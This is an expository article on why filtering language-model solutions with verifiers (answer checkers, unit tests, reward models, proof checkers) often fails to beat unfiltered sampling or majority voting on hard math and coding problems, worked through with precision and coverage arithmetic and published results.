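# Why filtering model-generated solutions with a verifier can fail to beat using no verifier on hard tasks

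## How verifier filtering works and what it is compared with

Verifier filtering aims to improve a language model's results by checking its solutions before using them. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, a checking procedure called a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and only the accepted solutions are shown to users or used as training examples. Researchers use the method mostly in mathematics and programming, where a solution is plainly right or wrong and checking often looks easier than solving. On hard problems, the filtered pipeline sometimes does no better than the same pipeline without the checking step. For example, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tried a range of filters on training answers and ended up using none of them.

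The generator is the model that writes the candidate solutions, and the verifier is whatever judges them. Filtering keeps the candidates the verifier accepts and discards the rest.

A problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, illustrates the method. A kennel has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3 kilograms. How much food do they need in a week? The answer is (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147 kilograms. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) prints four model-written solutions. Two get 147. Another adds 5 × 7 and 2 × 7 to get 49. The last leaves out the number of dogs and gets 35 + 21 = 56.

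Those four solutions came from different models, but suppose one generator had written them all. Its solve rate p on this problem, the share of its samples that are correct, would be 2/4. A verifier that accepts both 147s and rejects the other two solutions leaves a pool of only correct solutions. If it also accepts the 56 (a false positive), the pool holds three solutions, and its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 2/3. If it accepts the 56 and also rejects one of the 147s (a false negative), the pool holds one correct and one incorrect solution. Its precision is then 1/2, the same as the generator's solve rate, so filtering has not increased the share of correct solutions.

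*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this comparison as verifier gain, which is the fraction of accepted solutions that are correct, averaged over problems, minus the generator's average accuracy. When the verifier rejects every candidate for a problem, the paper uses the generator's unfiltered accuracy on that problem, since someone who needs an answer still has to pick one.

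### Choosing an answer and choosing training data

At inference, the simplest procedure is to sample solutions until the verifier accepts one, then return it. A common alternative is best-of-N, in which the verifier gives each of N candidates a score instead of a yes or no, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. Best-of-N always returns an answer, even when all N candidates are wrong. Other methods combine scoring with voting. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests one that adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

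The other use of verifier filtering is building training data, and the standard method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a simple version in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then used it to sample 100 new solutions to each training problem. They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and added those to the original data. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the enlarged set.

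Developers building a training set usually choose problems whose answers they already know, so the verifier can simply compare each solution with the answer key. At inference, there is no answer key for the user's question. A false positive there gives the user a wrong answer, whereas in training it adds one flawed example among thousands, and how much harm that does can only be determined by experiment.

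### What the verifier looks at

An answer checker compares the candidate's final answer with a reference answer. The same quantity can be written in many forms, and simple rules can fail to match them. *Trust but Verify!*, a survey of verifier designs by V, Rathee and Anand (2025), gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes". *MathArena*, by Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), runs language models on newly released mathematics competitions and uses a more careful check. The model puts its answer in a marked box, a parser turns the contents into a symbolic expression, and a computer algebra system tests whether that expression equals the reference. A language model then checks the answer as well, and people look at the cases where the two checks disagree. An answer checker ignores the reasoning before the final answer, so it accepts a solution that reaches the right number by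 bad reasoning.

For programs, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The tests check the program's behaviour only on those inputs. A proof checker is stricter, because it mechanically checks every inference in a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The software must also check that the generator has not altered the statement to be proved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of MathArena's later expansion, describes a dedicated tool for this. Formal proofs are harder for the generator to write than ordinary ones, and systems built for the task can cost more than $50 to run on a single problem.

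Without outside evidence from an answer key, tests or formal rules, the verifier has only the problem and the text of the candidate solution. Some trained verifiers, known as process reward models, score the reasoning trace (the written steps before the final answer) one step at a time. Liu and colleagues describe combining the step scores into one number by taking the lowest, the last or the average. V and colleagues explain that the training labels for these models are often indirect. A step counts as good if a language model, continuing from that point, can reach the right final answer within a fixed number of attempts.

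Other verifiers judge the solution as a whole. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that the solution is correct. A generative verifier is a language model that writes an assessment ending in a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". It can be an ordinary model with a suitable prompt, as in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. Such a verifier can be applied to almost any problem, including new questions with no answer key, but it relies only on its own understanding of the problem.

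### The no-verifier baselines

Whether a filter works depends on what it is compared with. At inference, the weakest baseline is a single sample from the generator, whose expected accuracy is the generator's average solve rate. A system that draws 64 samples and picks one with a verifier should beat that baseline, but part of its advantage may come simply from drawing 64 samples.

Majority voting is the fairer baseline because it uses the same number of samples as verifier filtering, but no verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it under the name self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples many solutions, ignores their reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. In the kennel example, 147 wins with two votes, while 49 and 56 get one each, so even a perfect verifier would not have improved the result.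 Wang and colleagues found large gains over a single solution on several benchmarks. Voting needs answers that can match one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct proofs or programs rarely match word for word, so a single sample is often the only simple baseline for those tasks.

Published comparisons do not always separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of drawing more samples. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator and a verifier together over several rounds. Its headline chart compares best-of-64 accuracy for methods with a verifier against single-sample accuracy for methods without one. The paper also includes majority voting as a separate baseline, and the comparison with that baseline is the one that shows what the verifier adds.

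In training, filtering can again be compared with two baselines. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 solutions, a tenth of them correct, and a perfect verifier keeps those 100. The baseline of equal dataset size trains on 100 solutions drawn at random from the 1,000, of which about ten are correct. Filtering beats it if training on a correct solution helps more than training on a random one. The baseline of equal sampling compute trains on all 1,000. This set includes the same 100 correct solutions, so filtering can only win if the 900 wrong ones make training worse. The gap between the two baselines grows as the solve rate falls, so the choice between them matters most on hard problems.

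Guha and colleagues compared filtering with two baselines. They generated 63,200 answers and, for each filter, trained on 31,600 of those that passed. One baseline used a random 31,600 of the original answers, and the other used all 63,200. They label the second "not compute-controlled" because training on twice as much data takes more computation. The larger baseline is more relevant to a developer whose main expense is sampling, and the equal-sized one to a developer short of training compute.

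Many earlier papers used neither. Yuan and colleagues compared fine-tuning on their filtered data with fine-tuning on the human-written solutions alone, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters. The result shows that adding correct model-written solutions helps, but not how much of the gain came from discarding the wrong ones, because they did not also train a model with the wrong ones left in. A 33-billion-parameter model did not improve (54.6% without the filtered data, 54.5% with it). That model got nearly 89 of its 100 attempts per training problem right, but these contained fewer than three distinct solutions on average, so the filter kept many repeated solutions.

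### What counts as a hard problem

A problem is hard for a generator if the generator's solve rate on it is low, so the same problem may be easy for another model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) measured each problem's solve rate over 2,048 samples and used it to sort the problems into five equal groups. These groups were better than human-assigned difficulty labels at predicting how much extra computation at inference would help.

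Equal-sized groups have a drawback when the generator is strong. Liu and colleagues found that one 72-billion-parameter model solved 76% of the problems in a standard test set in more than 80% of its attempts, so most of its second-hardest fifth consisted of problems it nearly always got right. They used fixed thresholds instead, classing a problem as hard if its solve rate was below 10%, medium from 10% to 50%, and easy above 50%. Zhou and colleagues averaged the solve rate over 15 models, which ranks problems by how widely solvable they are but can misjudge how hard a problem is for any one generator.

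Problems with a measured solve rate of zero can include both those the generator cannot solve and those it solves only rarely. A generator that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will fail 64 times in a row slightly more than half the time.

Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has two papers of 15 problems a year. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which, as *USA* (2026) points out, makes automatic marking unambiguous.
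- HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is another high-school competition; the February 2026 set has 33 problems.
- MATH is an older and larger collection of competition problems, and many papers use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500.
- LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, introduced, collects dated programming-contest problems and marks each program with hidden tests, about 17 per problem on average.

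None of these sets is hard any longer. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) lists MathArena's results as of September 18, 2026, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 100% on AIME 2026 and score 98.5% and 95.5%, respectively, on the February HMMT. A filter can improve almost nothing on these sets for the best models. The sets remain useful for smaller generators and for comparing methods, which is how *Beyond Benchmarks* now recommends using them.

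### The first GSM8K verifiers

The present form of the method comes largely from Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math problems, in 2021. Models of the time did badly on it. For example, a fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved about a fifth of the test problems.

They first fine-tuned a generator on the training problems. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made its samples too alike and lowered coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples. They then drew 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a separate verifier to predict these labels. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

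With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in model size. At 175 billion parameters, the verifier raised accuracy from 35% to 55%, according to figures Wang and colleagues cite. So a low average solve rate does not by itself prevent a verifier from helping. However, the baseline used one solution per problem while the verifier chose from 100, and majority voting over language-model samples was not yet the standard comparison.

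With few training problems, plain fine-tuning worked better than using a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a verifier trained on a small set learns to recognise the correct answers to those problems before it learns to recognise sound reasoning. Larger verifiers needed fewer problems to overtake fine-tuning. For the smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions grew to 400 and then began to fall, probably because enough sampling produces wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

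## The arithmetic of what a filter can gain

How much a filter improves a pool of solutions depends on three numbers: the generator's solve rate p, the share t of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the share f of wrong solutions that it accepts. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 solutions to a hard problem with p = 0.05, so that 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. A verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 accepts 40 of the correct solutions and 190 of the wrong ones. The precision is therefore 40 out of 230, or 17%.

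The general formula follows the same steps. A sample is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, so

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

As Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, point out, this is also the accuracy of a system that keeps sampling one problem until the verifier accepts something. Subtracting p gives the verifier gain, which Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, also use in their study of 37 models. For a single problem,

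gain = precision − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the results are:

| Solve rate p | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The verifier is right 80% of the time in every row, so its accuracy doesn't reflect the collapse in precision. A more accurate verifier can even be less useful. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that a verifier that rejects everything scores well when valid solutions are rare. At p = 0.01, it would be 99% accurate without ever accepting a valid solution.

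### The odds argument

The formula is easier to reason about in odds, the ratio of correct to wrong solutions. Before filtering, the odds are p/(1 − p). The verifier keeps a fraction t of the correct solutions and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by t/f. In the table, t/f is 4, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1 (a precision of 0.80), and odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99 (a precision of 0.04).

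A filter therefore helps only if t, the fraction of correct solutions it accepts, exceeds f, the fraction of wrong solutions it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of both leaves the share of correct solutions in the pool unchanged, and one with t below f lowers it. The difference t − f also appears as a condition for learning when the verifier's verdicts serve as training rewards.

The same calculation applies to medical screening, with disease in place of correctness. The review *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* uses the same numbers as above. If 5% of a population is sick and a test is right on 80% of both sick and healthy people, 17.4% of its positive results are correct. Language models that look for fabricated citations have the same problem. In *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of references are fabricated, only about 16% of those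 flagged by the best independent checker are actually fabricated.

For at least half the accepted solutions to be correct, t/f must be at least (1 − p)/p, which is 19 at p = 0.05 and 99 at p = 0.01. The false-positive rate must therefore be about as low as the solve rate, or lower. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, simulated the effect of false positives using stored solutions to 128 competition problems by Pythia-1.4B, a small model whose average solve rate was 1.3%. The verifier accepted every correct solution, and the system stopped working on a problem once it had an accepted answer. With an average of 16 attempts per problem and a false-positive rate of 1%, the system answered 13.6% of the problems correctly and 15.4% incorrectly. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it answered 12.7% correctly and 79.4% incorrectly.

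### Where the gain peaks

The gain is small when p is near 1 because there are few wrong solutions to remove. It is also small when p is near 0, because precision is then roughly p × t/f, which stays near 0 when t/f is fixed.

The peak lies where an increase in p stops raising precision faster than it raises p itself. The slope of precision is tf / (pt + (1 − p)f)², and setting it equal to 1 gives

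p = 1 / (1 + √(t/f)).

For t/f = 4, the peak is at p = 1/3, where the filter raises accuracy from 1/3 to 2/3. A better verifier moves the peak toward harder problems, but slowly because of the square root. Even at t/f = 100, the peak is at p = 0.09. In medicine, Balayla (2020) calls this point the prevalence threshold in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, and describes it as the level of prevalence below which a positive result rapidly loses its meaning.

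The filter looks better, though, when its gain is measured as a ratio instead of a difference. At p = 0.01 it nearly quadruples the share of correct solutions, from 1% to 3.9%. That could help someone who checks every accepted solution by hand, since it cuts the work per correct solution by almost three quarters. It does little for a user who receives one accepted answer, which is still wrong 96% of the time.

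### When the verifier also gets worse

So far t and f have stayed the same as the problems got harder, but a problem that is hard to solve is often hard to check too. If t falls to 0.5 and f rises to 0.3 on the problem with p = 0.05, t/f drops from 4 to 1.67 and precision drops from 0.17 to 0.08. The filter then adds 3 percentage points instead of 12.

Bae measured these rates for several reward models judging Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to problems that Llama solved less than 30% of the time. The problems came from MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each reward model's acceptance threshold let through about 5% of wrong solutions. The table compares the precision that the formula gives for the average rates with the precision in Bae's simulation, which allowed an average of two attempts per problem.

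| Verifier and problems | p | t | f | Precision from formula | Precision in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen process reward model, MATH-500 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| InternLM2 reward model, MATH-500 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| ArmorRM, GPQA | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Qwen process reward model, GPQA | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

A filter can help even when the solve rate is low. On hard mathematics, filtering with the Qwen model multiplied the odds of a correct solution by about 11. On the science questions, the same model accepted a smaller share of correct solutions than of wrong ones, so an unfiltered sample would have been better. ArmorRM accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rate (t = f), so it left accuracy about the same.

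### Why pooled figures mislead

A single precision figure for a whole benchmark can hide a failure on its hard problems. Suppose a verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and the generator writes 1,000 solutions to each of two problems, an easy one with p = 0.9 and a hard one with p = 0.1.

| Problem | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 810 | 30 | 0.96 |
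| Hard | 90 | 270 | 0.25 |
| Both pooled | 900 | 300 | 0.75 |

A system that resamples each problem until the verifier accepts a solution gives one answer per problem, so its accuracy is the average of 0.96 and 0.25, which is 0.61. That is 11 points above the generator's average accuracy of 0.5. Using the pooled precision of 0.75 instead would put the gain at 25 points, which is too high because the easy problem supplies 840 of the 1,200 accepted solutions. The pooled precision is the right figure for a training set made of all 1,200.

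Measured solve rates produce a similar gap. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies how false positives limit repeated sampling of code. It summarises Llama 3.1 8B's results on short programming tasks with a model that splits the tasks into two groups: 58% are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The unit tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give a pooled precision of 0.84, but resampling every task until a program passes gives an accuracy of only 0.72.

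In their model, programs accepted on later attempts are also less likely to be correct, because a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. One rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. Programs that pass on the first attempt are correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for those that pass on the second.

Pooling problems can also make a verifier that gives scores look better than it is, because high scores may partly reflect easy problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a language model that scored proposed fixes to real software bugs. A correct fix outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when fixes were pooled across bugs, but 75% of the time when both were for the same bug, which is the comparison a filter has to make.

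### What a limited number of samples can contain

Precision describes the solutions that the verifier accepts, but a system with a fixed budget may never generate a correct one. Each sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, so n independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that they include at least one correct solution is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of n = 8 samples is correct is about 8%, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports problems for which 1% or fewer of a model's samples are correct. A verifier can only select from the solutions the generator has sampled, so this chance, called coverage, limits even a perfect filter.

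An imperfect filter falls short of that limit. Iyengar derives the exact success rate for a system that draws n samples and returns a random one of those accepted, counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts none. Writing s = pt + (1 − p)f for the chance that the verifier accepts any given sample,

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

With p = 0.01, n = 8, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the verifier accepts at least one sample 84% of the time, but the system returns a correct answer only 3.3% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the success rate would be about 8%. As n grows, the imperfect verifier's success rate approaches its precision, 3.9%, but cannot exceed it.

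With a single sample, the formula reduces to pt, which is lower than p unless t is 1. A filter that may return nothing can therefore do worse than no filter. In the software example, the model fixed 32.5% of bugs with one attempt and no verifier. Accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the system made no second attempt.

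Sampling until acceptance avoids the empty result, but on hard problems it can stop too early. Dorner and colleagues show that the expected number of samples is 1/s. At p = 0.01, a perfect verifier would take 100 samples on average to accept one. The verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 would take about five, and would usually accept a solution before the generator had written a correct one.

### Which assumptions hold in practice

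These formulas assume that the samples for a problem are independent and that t and f are fixed within the problem. Independence holds well when a system sends a model the same prompt repeatedly with the same sampling settings. It fails when each attempt builds on the last, for example when the prompt includes the error message from a failed program.

Even with independent samples, applying the coverage formula to an average solve rate overstates coverage when solve rates vary across problems. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of 128 MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. Coverage calculated from each problem's own solve rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

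Error rates from one group of problems may not apply to another either. Medical statisticians have the same concern about diagnostic tests. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* explains that treating a test's error rates as constant across populations assumes that only disease status affects the result. The equivalent assumption for a verifier is that difficulty and subject matter don't affect its verdicts. Iyengar tested the consequences of this assumption on GPQA, with language models as judges. Using error rates averaged over all questions, the formula predicted that taking the majority of nine verdicts per solution instead of a single verdict would add 10 points of accuracy with 64 samples. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

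Within a problem, some wrong solutions are also more convincing than others. The precision formula still holds for a single check, because t and f can be averages, but this variation matters when a system checks the same solution repeatedly. If verdicts were independent, taking the majority of nine checks would raise t from 0.8 to 0.98 and lower f from 0.2 to 0.02. The ratio t/f would rise from 4 to 50, and precision at p = 0.05 would rise from 0.17 to 0.72. But real judges tend to make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Moving from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so t/f fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79.

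## Wrong solutions that the verifier accepts

A judge that checks the same solution again often repeats its mistake, and sampling more solutions doesn't remove false positives either. After each rejection, the system has the same chances as before of accepting a correct or a wrong solution. A larger budget makes the system more likely to end with an answer, but the chance that this answer is correct still equals the verifier's precision. In the earlier example with p = 0.05, that chance is 17%, whether the budget is ten samples or a million.

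If the verifier gives scores, the system can raise this ceiling by accepting only higher scores. A stricter threshold lowers both t and f, and Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy then depends on the ratio t/f among the very highest scores. If that ratio levels off at some value r, accuracy levels off at rp / (rp + 1 − p), no matter how many samples the system draws. With r = 20 and p = 0.05, the limit is 51%. Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows. The limit disappears only if the verifier gives its top scores exclusively to correct solutions.

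Accuracy at a small budget doesn't predict the limit it approaches as the budget grows. A small budget requires a low threshold, so accuracy depends on how well the verifier screens out the lowest-scoring solutions, whereas the limit depends on the few solutions with the highest scores. On one GSM8K question, Dorner and colleagues found two verifiers that gave the same accuracy at low budgets and very different accuracy at high ones.

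### Unit tests as the verifier

The best-known measurement of this ceiling dates from 2024 and uses models that are now old. Stroebl and colleagues tested models on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original unit tests cover only part of what a program should do. Other researchers had already written much more extensive tests for the same tasks, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard for correctness, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false positive.

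They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. For Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing program at all, they collected 1,000 per task on HumanEval. They removed tasks where the extended tests looked faulty, such as those where no program from any model that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. On 70 of the remaining 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, the original tests had a precision below 90%.

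One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals. Other incorrect programs passed the original tests even though they mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The lower a model's single-sample accuracy, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. The relationship was close to linear across several model families. If a strong model's single-sample accuracy is higher than a weak model's precision (the share of its accepted programs that are correct), the weak model can't catch up however many samples it draws. By this calculation, several models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

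Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs in 2026 and found that the share of wrong programs that pass, f, rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A weak model's wrong programs are probably so broken that almost any test catches them, while a strong model's are nearly right. The rise in f is compatible with the previous finding because the weak model writes many more wrong programs. Suppose the weak model solves a task 10% of the time, the strong model solves it 85% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of f, precision is 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one.

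A false-positive rate measured on one generator doesn't apply to another. When Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500 with a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, but unit tests can't be corrected this way because they have no threshold.

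### When another attempt does more harm than good

Across a mixed set of problems, precision falls with each attempt. This drop appeared over the first two attempts in the earlier two-group model of Llama 3.1 8B. The table extends that model to four attempts and adds the penalty for a false positive at which each attempt breaks even.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Accepted programs that are correct | Break-even cost of a false positive |
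|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 42% | 0.7 |
| 4 | over 99% | 38% | 0.6 |

The last column is the number of correct programs for each wrong one among those accepted on that attempt. If a correct program is worth 1, an attempt stops being worthwhile when the penalty for accepting a wrong one reaches this number. The system should stop after two attempts if the penalty is 1, and after one if it is 4. If the penalty is 8, it shouldn't try at all, even if computation is free.

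Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real samples. An accepted program scored 1 if it was correct, a task with no accepted program scored 0, and a false positive carried a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of each task's 200 programs. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and with a penalty of 4 it was 5 or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

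The result depends heavily on the penalty for a false positive. If there is no penalty, an extra attempt can never lower the score, because the system makes it only when it would otherwise return nothing. When the penalty was low, the Code Llama and Command models also benefited from many more attempts than Llama 3.1 70B did, since their share of false positives grew slowly. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, and they didn't estimate how much harm a false positive does in practice. The harm could be very great in security software and small in a draft that a programmer will read anyway.

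### Newer models and model-written tests

Later studies also find that wrong solutions can pass tests. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) asked models to write post-conditions, which are formal statements of what a function's output must satisfy. Of Claude 3.7's post-conditions that passed hand-written tests, 9.6% failed when automatically generated tests were added. The hand-written tests already covered every branch of the code, so tests with full branch coverage can still accept wrong solutions.

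Tests from real software projects have the same weakness. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) had three models rewrite commits from open-source projects, ran the projects' own tests, and then compared the results by hand with the human-written code. Some code that passed was still wrong, including empty patches, in which the model changed nothing. If the old code passed the project's tests, an empty patch will too.

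The larger test suites that researchers treat as ground truth also miss errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found that programs that passed all of a benchmark's tests could still give different outputs from one another on new inputs. If an input has only one correct output, at least one of those programs must be wrong. False-positive rates measured against these suites are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

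An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) was more favourable. Of the 28 defects it found in the verifiers of a benchmark for coding agents, only two let incorrect work pass. However, such an audit may miss false positives, because a wrongly accepted solution looks like a success and gives developers less reason to look for a fault than a rejected one does.

Users rarely supply tests with a request, so a deployed system often has to write its own. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 programs per task from each of five models and used model-written tests to choose one. The table shows three of its results as percentages of tasks.

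| Generator and benchmark | First sample correct | Chosen program correct | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 52.1 | 75.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval+ | 64.5 | 72.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval+ | 83.7 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

Selection helped in all three cases. It achieved about two thirds of a perfect verifier's gain on LiveCodeBench, but less than a third on HumanEval+. Across the models and benchmarks, the system chose a wrong program on 4% to 21% of tasks even though a correct one was available.

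He and colleagues then added a misleading sentence to each task description without changing the task itself. Wrong solutions that passed the model-written tests became more common for every model and benchmark. The tests included fewer inputs that contradicted the misleading sentence, so they missed the mistakes it caused. Removing the sentence from only the test-writing prompt reduced these errors, but writing more tests from the misleading description helped little.

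### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

An answer checker can accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning. This is harmless to someone who needs only the answer, but it matters when the user wants the reasoning, as in a proof, or when the whole solution becomes a training example.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check model-generated solutions step by step on problems from MATH-500, AIME and Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. In one solution, the model assumed three values of an unknown function without justification and still reached the right answer. For the strongest generator, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, flawed reasoning behind correct answers was more common on the harder sets.

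Drawing more samples didn't close the gap between automatic and human grades. Flawed solutions also inflated coverage more than they inflated best-of-N accuracy, and the gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy shrank when people did the grading. Part of what looks like a verifier's failure to pick out correct solutions is therefore a shortage of sound ones. The human graders were strict, though, and counted a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step, even if that step could have been filled in.

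Synthetic problems allow an exact check. In iGSM, a program generates grade-school word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in each manatee, and records which quantities each step of the solution needs. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (124 million parameters) on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each length, including problems longer than any in training.

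| Operations in the problem | Answers that are correct | Correct answers with an invalid reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

As the problems get longer, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid derivation. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, and 384 of those traces were well formed, used only quantities they had defined, and contained no arithmetic errors. A verifier that checked only form and arithmetic would have accepted these 384, although nearly all of them used a wrong quantity in some step.

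Some of these wrong quantities may have had the same value as the right ones. The check compares names, so using the number of salivary glands in place of the number of manatees counts as an error even if both are 21. The model is also tiny and was not trained on problems of this length, so the percentages are little evidence of how often large models make such errors.

Short answers make the problem worse because they are easy to guess. All iGSM arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is an integer from 0 to 22. Zero is especially common because any product that includes a zero is zero, and always answering 0 scores about 15%. If a generator derives the answer properly in 1% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, the precision formula gives the share of accepted solutions that contain a valid derivation.

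| Answer format | Chance that a guess is right | Accepted solutions with a valid derivation |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 2% |
| Four options | 25% | 4% |
| iGSM, always answering 0 | 15% | 6% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 91% |

The last row matches the AIME format and assumes that every integer is equally likely. A model that guesses from a pattern in the problem will be right more often than that, so the true figure would be lower. Checking a long numerical answer still filters out far more bad reasoning than checking a multiple-choice letter.

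It is less clear how much invalid traces harm a model trained on them. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces they had deliberately damaged while keeping the final answers correct. Scrambling the words in the first tenth of each trace's sentences did not measurably reduce accuracy. The resulting model solved 60.1% of problems with 23 operations, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces, although none of the traces it generated were valid. Replacing each trace with one from an unrelated problem reduced accuracy much more. That model still correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, mostly the short ones, but only about 17% of the longer problems, little better than always answering 0.

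Checking every step would catch more bad reasoning, but the available checkers are weak. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o did poorly at identifying flawed solutions with correct answers. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that step-checking verifiers are unstable and expensive, so evaluators use them less often than answer checkers.

### Proof checkers

Barring a software bug, a formal proof checker avoids both kinds of false positive because it accepts only valid proofs of the stated theorem. Its f is therefore zero, and its precision is 100% however low the solve rate is. This makes large searches on hard problems worthwhile. Suppose a generator finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts on average. In 30,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one, which the checker will identify. A verifier that accepted 1% of wrong proofs would pass about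 300 of them in the same search, alongside an average of three valid ones.

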